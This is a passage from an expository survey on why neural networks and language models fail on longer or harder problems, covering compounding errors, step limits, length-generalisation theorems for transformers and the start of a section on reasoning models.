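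*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) raised the average score to 97.20% with a single network trained on all 30 tasks without hints. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over all the candidates, which blurs as the number of candidates grows. In half of its channels, this network keeps only the best candidates and counts how many are tied.

These averages give credit for partly correct answers. But a stricter version of the network, which can use numbers only to compare them, got every test input completely right on 9 of the 12 tasks it suits. One of the nine was depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, and the network also performed it perfectly on graphs with 96 and 128 nodes.

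Some of the remaining errors come from the training data. The score for finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another was 90.0%, because small random graphs rarely contain the difficult cases. Training also on small graphs where several trained networks disagreed raised the score to 97.1%. Other errors come from the network's design. For example, string matching requires a count that the network cannot store.

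Mohsenvand also trained the network on 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two variables or negated variables. A clause such as (A or B) means that if A is false, B must be true. A conventional program can solve 2-SAT efficiently by following chains of these implications, and the network can combine them in a similar way. After training on formulas with at most 16 variables, three copies made one mistake in total on formulas with 500 variables.

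A network can fail on a problem that has an efficient algorithm, because it may be unable to carry that algorithm out. Conventional programs easily solve systems of parity equations, where each equation specifies whether an odd or even number of three variables are true. Mohsenvand proved that this network cannot learn to tell which of these systems have a solution, and in the experiments its answers were unrelated to whether one existed.

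## Why does accuracy collapse?

Accuracy on harder instances can collapse for at least five reasons. A solver may run out of sequential steps, make small errors that add up, follow a rule that works only on easy instances, receive inputs it can't represent, or meet problems too unlike its training examples. Several of these can happen at once, and accuracy figures alone rarely show which are responsible, but each leaves different evidence.

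| Cause | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Too few sequential steps | Accuracy recovers when the same solver runs for longer |
| Compounding errors | Each step is nearly always right, but accuracy falls as steps are added |
| A rule that fits only the easy data | The wrong answers match those of another rule, and more steps don't help |
| No representation of the input | Even easy instances fail if they contain the new symbol, position or magnitude |
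| Distance from the training examples | Unfamiliar instances fail, even when they are easier |

### Too few sequential steps

The prefix-sum networks show this cause most clearly, because simple counting proves that they must fail without more iterations. The last output for a 512-bit string depends on every input bit, including the first. In the recall networks of *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, each iteration has five convolutional layers, four in the repeated block and one that merges the puzzle with the features. The input and output layers add four more. Each filter is three positions wide, so a layer can carry information only one position along the string. After the 30 iterations of training, the network has

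30 × 5 + 4 = 154 layers

and its last output can depend only on the last 155 bits. The number of ones among the other 357 bits is equally likely to be odd or even, so no choice of weights could beat a coin toss on the last output. Carrying information across the whole string takes at least 102 iterations. The networks trained with the progressive loss reached their best accuracy at iteration 237, so they probably moved information at less than the maximum speed.

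A network needs enough layers to carry information across the string, but having enough does not guarantee that it will solve longer strings. The feed-forward networks in the same study had 124 layers, more than enough for a 48-bit string. They solved 99.8% of unseen 32-bit strings but only 27% of 48-bit ones. Weight-tied networks without recall solved 95% of the 48-bit strings at their best iteration.

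In a transformer, attention can carry information any distance in one layer, but the number of layers is still fixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for selected words. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. Each written word requires another pass through the network, so written reasoning adds sequential steps. This evidence is less conclusive than the argument from the fixed number of layers, because a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel.

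Limits on steps also affect agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. When *Odysseys* (2026) raised the limit from 100 to 200 steps per web task, Claude Opus 4.6 went from completing 44.5% of tasks perfectly to 76.5%. Many of its failures at 100 steps were therefore tasks it had not finished.

A task with many operations does not necessarily need many sequential steps. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for tasks in a computer terminal. In each turn, an agent can read the results of its earlier commands before choosing the next ones. The paper estimated how many turns a task needs by finding the smallest turn limit at which a model still succeeded. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model solved, 94% needed at most three turns. The number of turns a task needed helped predict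 its difficulty even after accounting for the number of operations.

### Compounding errors

A solver with enough steps can still fail because it occasionally gets one wrong. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With p at 0.999, the whole solution is right 90% of the time for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000.

This gradual decline can look sudden when the number of steps grows faster than the measure of difficulty. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right, however many disks there are, would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, so its accuracy would seem to collapse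 on a chart against the number of disks.

The same formula makes small improvements valuable. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln s / ln p

If errors at each step are independent, a solver that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets the solver complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

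### Do errors really follow the formula?

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that errors are independent and permanent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls it a useful null model but not an established law. Measurements fall both above and below its predictions.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), Hou, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do repetitive tasks without tools. These included replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet and adding long whole numbers. They rejected the formula for all 19 combinations of model and task setting. The length around which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 symbols.

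Hou and colleagues describe the decline for an output of length N as

accuracy = exp(−βNαᴺ⁻¹)

where β is a basic error rate and α makes errors more frequent in longer outputs. If β is 0.0001 and α is 1.05, accuracy is 95% at length 50 but 29% at length 100. With α at 1, which gives the case of independent errors, it would still be 99% at length 100. Other formulas with two parameters fit the measurements about as well, so the data establish the faster decline but not its mechanism. In the letter task, no answer depends on another, so mistakes in an intermediate result can't be the cause.

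One possible reason is that a model's earlier mistakes make it more likely to err again. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models update a running total over many turns and replacing their earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. More wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, even for very large models. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

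But this mechanism can't explain a fall in exact accuracy when one error counts as failure, because that score depends only on how reliable each step is when every earlier step was correct. The same issue complicates a result in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), where accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, so the 44% comes largely from runs that had already gone wrong.

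*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports a faster decline for some agents. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply 33% on tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. But if each step were equally reliable, correlation would raise the completion rate, because mistakes that cluster in a few runs leave more runs without any, just as clustered mistakes left more Sudoku boards fully correct. The longer tasks must have contained less reliable steps or differed from the short ones in some other way.

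In other tests, average accuracy falls much more slowly than the formula predicts. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a complete list of simple arithmetic steps to carry out in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. The average share of correct first answers fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Given 63% at 5 steps, the formula predicts about 0.02% at 95.

Averaging over different models explains at least part of this difference, because the strongest models keep the average up after the weaker ones have failed. Many failures also involved more than an isolated arithmetic slip, as some models gave no answer, answered too early or left out steps. Accuracy fell by a further 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones, so the number of steps was not the only source of difficulty.

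Averaging over tasks creates a similar problem. The research organisation METR plots agents' success rates against the time a person needs for each task. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it progresses through a task, abandoning an earlier hypothesis that the risk is constant. But an average curve can show a falling failure rate even when the rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. The average curve then implies a failure rate of 4.6% per step over the first 10 steps and 1.8% over the next 40, because the agent has failed most of the harder tasks by step 10 and the easier ones dominate the rest of the curve.

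Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that mixtures of this kind can produce the curves behind such conclusions. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show whether an agent always fails on certain tasks or fails on different ones each time. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the risk declines. For the five strongest models in an earlier data release, the evidence suggested that the risk rises at some point. That finding depends on several untestable assumptions, and the result for a newer release varied with how METR had obtained the human times. A task's difficulty for an agent may also grow faster than the time a person needs, which would produce the same pattern.

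Current models still lose accuracy on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate chains of events in three-dimensional scenes. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their initial level when the chain grew to 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, so the software around a model can affect how quickly its accuracy falls.

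### When a solver can correct itself

The formula pⁿ does not apply if a solver can repair its mistakes and only the final answer matters. Suppose each step spoils a correct state with probability 0.1% and repairs a spoiled one with probability 10%. The state is then correct about 99% of the time, however long the solver runs. The maze networks with recall, which could recover from erased features, work more like this solver.

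Language models correct themselves less reliably. When *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let them continue, the models corrected the error in 27% of cases. In Panda and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points when a response was counted as correct if any of its answers was right, not only the first, so models almost never recovered after giving a wrong answer.

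An external procedure can correct errors before they spread. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER gives each step of a task to a separate call to a language model. It collects answers until one leads every other by k votes, and discards responses whose form suggests an error. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chosen answer is right with probability

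1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

A Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. If each vote on a move had a 99% chance of being right, accepting a move once it led by three votes would give a 34% chance of getting every move right. Requiring a lead of four would raise that to 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. MAKER, which uses this kind of voting, completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

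Voting in this way works only if the votes' errors are largely independent and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Someone must also divide the task into suitable steps. MAKER's success therefore shows that errors need not compound in a long calculation, but not that a model can work out the steps of an unfamiliar problem.

### Rules that fit only the easy data

A solver can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it has learned the wrong rule. For prefix sums, one such rule would be to count only the 1s among the last 32 bits. This rule gives the right output at every position of every 32-bit string, so training on such strings could never expose the mistake.

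On a 33-bit string, the rule gets the last output wrong whenever the first bit is a one, which happens half the time. Each additional bit halves the exact accuracy again. On a 48-bit string, every output is right only if the first 16 bits are all zeros, which is true of one string in 65,536.

This decline has the same shape as compounding errors with p = 0.5, so a chart of accuracy against length couldn't distinguish the two causes, but the positions of the errors could. The 32-bit rule never makes a mistake in the first 32 outputs, whereas random errors could occur anywhere.

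The feed-forward networks did not learn exactly this rule, since they solved 27% of the 48-bit strings. But they were almost as accurate as the weight-tied networks on 32-bit strings, and the two differed greatly on longer ones, so the training strings did not determine how a network would perform on longer strings. The training method also matters. Recall networks trained with a loss that penalised long running times solved 72% of 512-bit strings, compared with 97% for those trained with the progressive loss.

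To identify a wrong rule, researchers need instances on which the candidate rules give different answers. Mazes with loops were such instances for dead-end filling. The theorems in the next section are about when short training examples are enough to rule out the wrong rules.

### Inputs the network can't represent

A solver can fail before it applies any rule because the input contains symbols or positions it was not trained on. HRM and TRM fail this way on the digits 10 to 16 in larger Sudoku grids. Similarly, a transformer that learns a vector for each position has no trained vector for positions beyond the longest training input. These failures begin exactly where the new symbol or position appears, and they affect easy instances too.

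Numbers of a size not seen in training can cause a less obvious version of the problem. The program-synthesis network described below passes each number through the function tanh, which squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. Unless the numbers are rescaled first, 10 and 1,000 both become 1 at ordinary computer precision, so the network can't tell them apart, however many layers or iterations are added.

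The size of the numbers doesn't always matter much, however. Panda and colleagues varied the starting numbers in their arithmetic procedures and found that accuracy was only about four percentage points higher for numbers between 0 and 1 than for larger ones. In every range, accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, so the size of the starting numbers can't account for most of the decline.

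### Distance from the training examples

A problem can contain only familiar symbols and still be unlike anything in the training data. This difference is usually hard to measure, but Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured it for small programs in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They generated about seven million programs, each a formula with up to six operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a formula and had to write a formula that reproduced them all.

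Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between formulas both by structure, comparing small pieces of the trees that show how the operations fit together, and by behaviour, comparing the shapes of the graphs. For each measure, they trained networks on formulas from the central 80% of the collection and tested them on other central formulas and on the outer 20%.

| What is unfamiliar in the outer group | Central formulas solved | Outer formulas solved | Relative change |
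|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | none |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | −30% |

The networks matched unfamiliar graphs as often as familiar ones, but they were worse at writing formulas with unfamiliar structures. Allowing ten attempts raised the scores, but only to 42% for familiar structures and 31% for unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did not close this gap.

A stricter version of the experiment kept only the shortest formula for each behaviour, which removed alternative ways of writing the same function. Accuracy on unfamiliar structures then fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, a relative drop of over 55%. With so few successes, the relative drop is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

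When networks were tested on formulas from a different distribution than their training data, the formulas they solved were on average closer to a training example than those they failed on. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as interpolation, meaning the networks combine nearby examples instead of building solutions from basic principles. The pattern is consistent with interpolation but doesn't prove it, because formulas far from the training data may also be harder for other reasons. Length doesn't seem to be one of them, since the networks failed on roughly the same share of short and long formulas. The networks were also small and wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning.

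The training examples affected how well the networks solved problems unlike those they were trained on. Networks trained on formulas with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of similar test problems but only about 10% of those in the other two test sets. Networks trained on formulas that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each of the three sets.

Difficulty and distance from the training data are easier to separate when the unfamiliar instances are the easy ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid until they are in order. The training data were a million random boards, each followed by the moves a conventional solving program made. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it reproduced the program's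 exact moves.

One learned solver was nearly perfect on the well-scrambled boards that make up most of its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on easier ones. It failed on a board one move from the solution. Given a solved board, it made several moves and then tried an impossible one. It assigned its initial wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so it gave no sign of uncertainty. Neither a shortage of steps nor compounding errors can explain the drop in accuracy, because the easier boards need fewer moves.

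Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no such starting boards. Every training solution passed through nearly solved positions, but the text given to the model showed the board only at the start. The model had therefore learned to finish a puzzle after a long series of moves, but not to start from a nearly finished one. HRM's failures on nearly complete Sudoku grids had a similar cause.

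## What can be proved about training on short inputs?

If the rule behind a problem is simple enough, the answers to short inputs can determine the answers to all longer ones. Researchers have calculated how long the training inputs must be for several kinds of rule. For one standard model of transformers with two or more layers, they have proved that no general method of calculating this length exists.

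The faulty prefix-sum rule from the previous section counts only the 1s among the last 32 bits, so training on strings of up to 32 bits cannot rule it out. More generally, how long must the training strings be to guarantee that any two rules that agree on all of them also agree on every longer string?

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, named this length the length complexity. It depends on how complicated the rules can be, since complicated rules can agree on more strings before they differ. Let each rule be a program that accepts or rejects strings, and consider every pair of programs E and E′ of size at most c where E accepts some string that E′ rejects. The length complexity is

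f(c) = max over all such pairs of min { |w| : E accepts w and E′ rejects w }

where |w| is the length of the string w. In words, find the shortest string that separates each pair, and take the longest of these. A learner that has the right answer for every string up to this length can discard each program that gets any of them wrong. All the remaining programs of size c or less give the same answers at every length.

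Finite automata are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. Their length complexity is small. Chen and colleagues showed that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify any automaton with c states. Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes two states, so strings of up to two bits suffice. The faulty rule takes about 4.3 billion states (2³²), because the machine has to remember the last 32 bits. A learner that always chose the automaton with the fewest states would therefore never choose the faulty rule over the true one.

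E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner that chooses the simplest rule fitting the data will eventually find the right one in any class of rules that a computer can list and check. His theorem does not specify when this happens, and sometimes no one can calculate it. Chen and colleagues proved that a computable limit on the training length exists exactly when a computer can decide whether any two programs in the class always give the same answers. Given such a limit, the computer could compare the two programs on every string up to that length. No computable limit exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, because no computer can decide whether any two of them always give the same answers.

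### A programming language for transformers

The rules that are simple for a transformer differ from those that are simple for an automaton. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used a restricted version, RASP-L, to predict which tasks transformers would generalise on. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data.

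In one of their tests, a transformer had to count from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. They also got transformers to generalise on addition and on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) by rewriting the tasks so that short programs could solve them. But they did not expect perfect results at every length, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that no RASP-L program could solve a task.

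Later work uses C-RASP, a precisely defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program has no loops. At each position in a string, it can count how many earlier positions meet a condition, compare the counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep. Here it is in plain notation, where "opened" and "closed" are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far:

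```
1  enough_opened:  opened - closed >= 0
2  not_too_deep:   opened - closed <= 4
3  fine_here:      enough_opened and not_too_deep
4  fine_so_far:    fine_here holds at every position up to this one
5  balanced:       opened = closed
6  accept:         fine_so_far and balanced
```

The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so line 5 holds at the end. But after the third bracket, opened minus closed is −1, so line 4 fails and the program rejects the string. Line 4 checks a condition that itself depends on counts, so the program has a depth of two, which corresponds to a transformer with two layers.

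No C-RASP program can compute parity, which is the last output of the prefix-sum task. This is consistent with the success of weight-tied networks on that task, because C-RASP describes transformers with a fixed number of layers, whereas those networks ran for more iterations on longer strings.

### A guarantee without a number

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves much of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each maximum length n, the learner chooses a transformer that gives the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols and has a complexity penalty close to the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

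If a C-RASP program solves the task, there is some length N₀ such that, whenever n exceeds N₀, every transformer chosen this way using training inputs of up to n/2 symbols is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. This holds because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs cover the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

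The theorem gives no value for N₀, but C-RASP predicted the results of ordinary training well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Of 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. The transformers generalised on all 13 sets with programs and failed on the other four. For example, they failed to learn to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b, although an automaton with only two states can do this.

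The training settings were chosen partly by how well the networks did on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the results on strings of 101 to 150 symbols are a clean test of generalisation.

### The first limits on training length

Chen and colleagues calculated upper limits on how long the training inputs must be for some C-RASP programs. For programs of depth one, the required length grows no faster than the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a limit for a restricted set of programs of depth two.

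Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived limits for transformers directly by showing that a short string can stand in for a long one. Suppose a transformer's answer depends only on the proportion of each symbol. A string of a million bits, 60% of them 1s, then gets the same answer as a string of five bits with three 1s. If the trained transformer matches the target on the short string, it must match it on the long one too. A short string can usually match the proportions only approximately, so the required length grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For one-layer transformers, the required length N is at most proportional to

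max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷S⁶τ² / ε² )

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L reflects the size of the weights, and S is the number of different symbols. The transformer can use positional patterns that repeat every Δ positions and exact distances of up to τ positions. When the second term is larger, halving the permitted error quadruples the limit, and doubling the number of symbols multiplies it by 64. These are upper limits, and much shorter strings may be enough.

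Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as averaging the bits at every fifth position. As the test strings grew longer, the error rose and then levelled off, and it reached a lower level when the training strings were longer. This fits the theory, although the experiments did not test the exact powers in the formula.

### Why there is no formula for two layers

Yang and colleagues proved that no computable limit covers all C-RASP programs of depth two. Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that no computer program can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any of these equations into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution.

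They first split the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z. The value of each variable is the number of times its letter appears in the string. A program can check addition by comparing counts, but multiplication takes more work. The equation 3 · 2 = 6, for example, becomes

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

with three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that allow the program to check the blocks. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Every block of z's must therefore be as long as the run of x's, and there is one such block for each y. The full program joins the strings for all the steps and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

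If the equation has a solution, this program and one that rejects everything first disagree on a string that encodes a solution. Otherwise, they never disagree. If a limit on the length of the first disagreement were computable, a program could test every string up to that limit and so decide whether the equation has a solution. No program can decide this for all equations, so no such limit is computable. The length complexity therefore grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

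This result concerns the worst programs of a given size. No formula based on program size can give a sufficient training length for every two-layer transformer task, but some of these tasks may not need enormous training strings.

The earlier limits still hold because they apply to narrower classes. The depth-two programs that Chen and colleagues studied cannot include constants like the 4 in the bracket program, and Yang and colleagues proved that such programs cannot recognise brackets of bounded depth. Izzo and colleagues assumed that small changes inside the transformer cause only limited changes in its output, which seems to rule out the sharp comparisons in C-RASP.

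### Limits for fixed-precision transformers

The impossibility result applies to transformers that can count precisely over inputs of any length. A transformer that rounds the numbers inside its attention to a fixed precision can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues proved that these fixed-precision transformers do have a computable length complexity, which grows exponentially with their size.

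No better general limit is possible. A program that accepts strings with at least 1,048,576 a's is very short, because that number has only 21 binary digits. But on every string of up to 1,048,575 symbols, it gives the same answer as a program that rejects everything. Because their precision is fixed, these transformers cannot decide whether there are more a's than b's for strings of arbitrary length.

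Even a modest length limit can require an impossible number of examples, since there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of up to 1,000 bits. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed that the learner needs only the strings with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then a b". This reduces the required number of examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

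Their result may also explain an apparent exception to the C-RASP predictions, the task of accepting strings with an even number of a's but no more than k. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can do this by listing the permitted numbers, yet in experiments, transformers failed to generalise even when k was only 50. The program's length grows in proportion to k, so the upper limit on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. A program that checks only whether there are more than k a's grows with the number of digits in k, so the limit for that task is polynomial in k. Zetzsche and colleagues found that transformers generalised much better on this second kind of task. Since these are upper limits, they make the explanation plausible but do not prove that the first task needs so many examples.

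### A few long examples or many short ones

Real training uses only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculated how the number and length of training examples jointly affect generalisation in fixed-precision transformers. They assume that some transformer computes the right answers and that the learner finds a transformer that fits every training example.

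To compare the two transformers, Henry and colleagues built an automaton that reads a string and detects any disagreement. It can never return to a state it has left, so it can change state fewer than some number C of times, and C depends on the size of the transformers. A string that is too short may end before the automaton reaches a state that exposes a disagreement. With s equally likely letters, each new letter moves the automaton on with a probability of at least 1/s, unless it has already reached a final state. The chance that a random string of K letters is long enough to reach a final state is therefore at least

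a_C(K) = P(at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s)

If the learner trains on N random strings of up to K letters, then with high probability its error rate on strings of any greater length is limited by

error ≤ ρB / (N · a_C(K))

where ρ = s/(s − 1), and B depends on the size of the transformers and the level of confidence required.

Suppose there are two letters and C is 10. With strings of 10 letters, every try has to succeed, so a_C is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. With 20 letters, a_C is the chance of at least 10 heads in 20 coin tosses, which is 0.59. Doubling the string length therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. The next table starts from a case that requires a million strings of 10 letters.

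| Maximum length K | a_C(K) | Strings needed | Total letters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6,500 | 97,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 33,000 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 980 | 39,000 |

Beyond about 30 letters, nearly every string is informative, and longer ones only add computation. Below 10 letters, a_C is zero and there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. Henry and colleagues also proved that for some tasks the error does depend on N and a_C in this way, so the advantage of longer strings does not come only from a weakness in the proof.

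They tested the prediction by training transformers in the ordinary way on three kinds of task. One was to detect whether a string contained every letter of an alphabet. With an alphabet of 15 equally likely letters, a random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, and a random string of 75 letters 92% of the time. The other tasks were to count alternating blocks of a's and b's, and to list the letters that had so far followed the current one.

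When the training examples were longer, the transformers needed far fewer of them to handle strings five times as long as those in training. More complex tasks required longer examples and more of them, while the transformer's size made relatively little difference. Henry and colleagues repeated the training ten times but kept only the runs that fitted every training example, as the theory assumes. The experiments support the general pattern, but the constants in the formula are too large for it to predict how many examples a real network needs.

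### Longer chains of written reasoning

The theorems above do not model the training process. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) modelled it in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, for a one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps. The transformer has to follow a chain of changes to a state. At each step, it must find the next change in the input, apply it and write down the new state.

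How far the transformer generalises depends on how the task changes the state. If the states are positions on a dial and the changes are rotations, only one rotation leads from any given position to another. With rotations, after training on chains of one and two steps, the transformer could follow chains of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of its vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the changes are permutations, many of them have the same effect on a given state. For example, 24 of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards move the second card to the fifth place. For these tasks, Huang, Wen and colleagues could guarantee generalisation only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

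They attribute the difference to attention. With permutations, the transformer can attend to the wrong part of the input and still get the right answer, so training concentrates its attention less on the right part. The remaining attention to irrelevant parts does little harm in a short chain, but it does more in a longer chain, which has more irrelevant parts.

Repeated self-training can overcome this limit. The transformer solves chains twice as long as those it trained on, then trains on its own solutions and doubles the length again. Ten doublings take it from chains of two steps to chains of 2,048. Huang, Wen and colleagues proved that the doubling can continue up to the longest chains the vocabulary allows, and their experiments showed the same pattern. A later section covers self-training in practice.

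The proof depends on several simplifications. Only part of the attention mechanism can learn, and it trains separately from the part that applies each change. Every step also uses a new variable name, so longer chains require a larger vocabulary.

The growing vocabulary is important. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that with a fixed vocabulary, written reasoning that fits C-RASP can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a highly parallel computation can solve in a fixed number of stages. Following a series of permutations of five objects is widely believed to be outside this class.

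If the vocabulary can grow, a transformer can learn to imitate any computer program in a way that generalises to longer runs. Kraus and colleagues give each memory location its own symbol, so the transformer can find it by name instead of by position. They also record each change of value, so the transformer can find the current value by counting. For example, if a location has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now contain 1. In their experiments, these two ways of writing the program's steps improved generalisation to longer problems.

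### From ideal learners to ordinary training

Apart from the work of Huang, Wen and colleagues, these theorems assume a learner that uses a known principle to choose among the rules that fit its training data perfectly. Ordinary training adjusts weights gradually on a limited sample and may settle on a different rule. A guarantee for the ideal learner therefore does not carry over to a trained network.

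Yang and colleagues argue that the negative results apply to ordinary training, because a task that is hard for an ideal learner with every short string should be even harder for ordinary training with only some of them. But a particular network can still learn the right rule from short inputs despite the lack of a general guarantee, even if no one could have calculated in advance that those inputs were long enough.

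Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalised from training lengths of 50 to test lengths of 150, or from 40 to 500, but accuracy always declined eventually as inputs grew longer. These transformers were large enough to represent the correct solution, so the problem must lie in what they learned. The training strings may have been too short to rule out every wrong rule, or the training method may have favoured a wrong rule over a simpler correct one. Current bounds are too loose to show which explanation applies to a given network.

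Some evidence from arithmetic also suggests that longer examples matter more than larger models. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which language models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on 15-digit additions, and none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit additions allowed models to add 60-digit numbers, while adding more examples beyond a certain number made little difference.

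## Do reasoning language models keep working as puzzles get harder?

Reasoning language models become less accurate as puzzles get harder, and on many puzzles their accuracy eventually falls to zero. Newer models solve puzzles that models from early 2025 could not, but in tests with adjustable difficulty they still fail beyond some point.

It is harder to say whether reasoning language models generalise beyond their training than whether the maze and Sudoku solvers do. Researchers know exactly which puzzles those solvers trained on, so they can pick test puzzles that are larger or harder than all of them. A language model trains on a vast amount of text, and outsiders rarely know everything in it. Researchers therefore use puzzles whose difficulty they can adjust, such as the Towers of Hanoi with different numbers of disks, and assume that large instances are rarer in the training text than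 small ones. This is only an approximation, because a written-out solution for 12 disks may be rare on the web, but programs that print the solution for any number of disks are common.

Published exams have a worse version of this problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. This may be because the older questions were in the models' training data.

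A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is a form of test-time compute, like the extra iterations of a weight-tied network, and is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved one of 300 logic puzzles with reasoning turned off and 81 at the highest reasoning setting, even though 35% of requests at that setting failed before the model returned an answer.

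### The Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The last column of the table shows roughly where the models' accuracy had fallen to zero or close to it.

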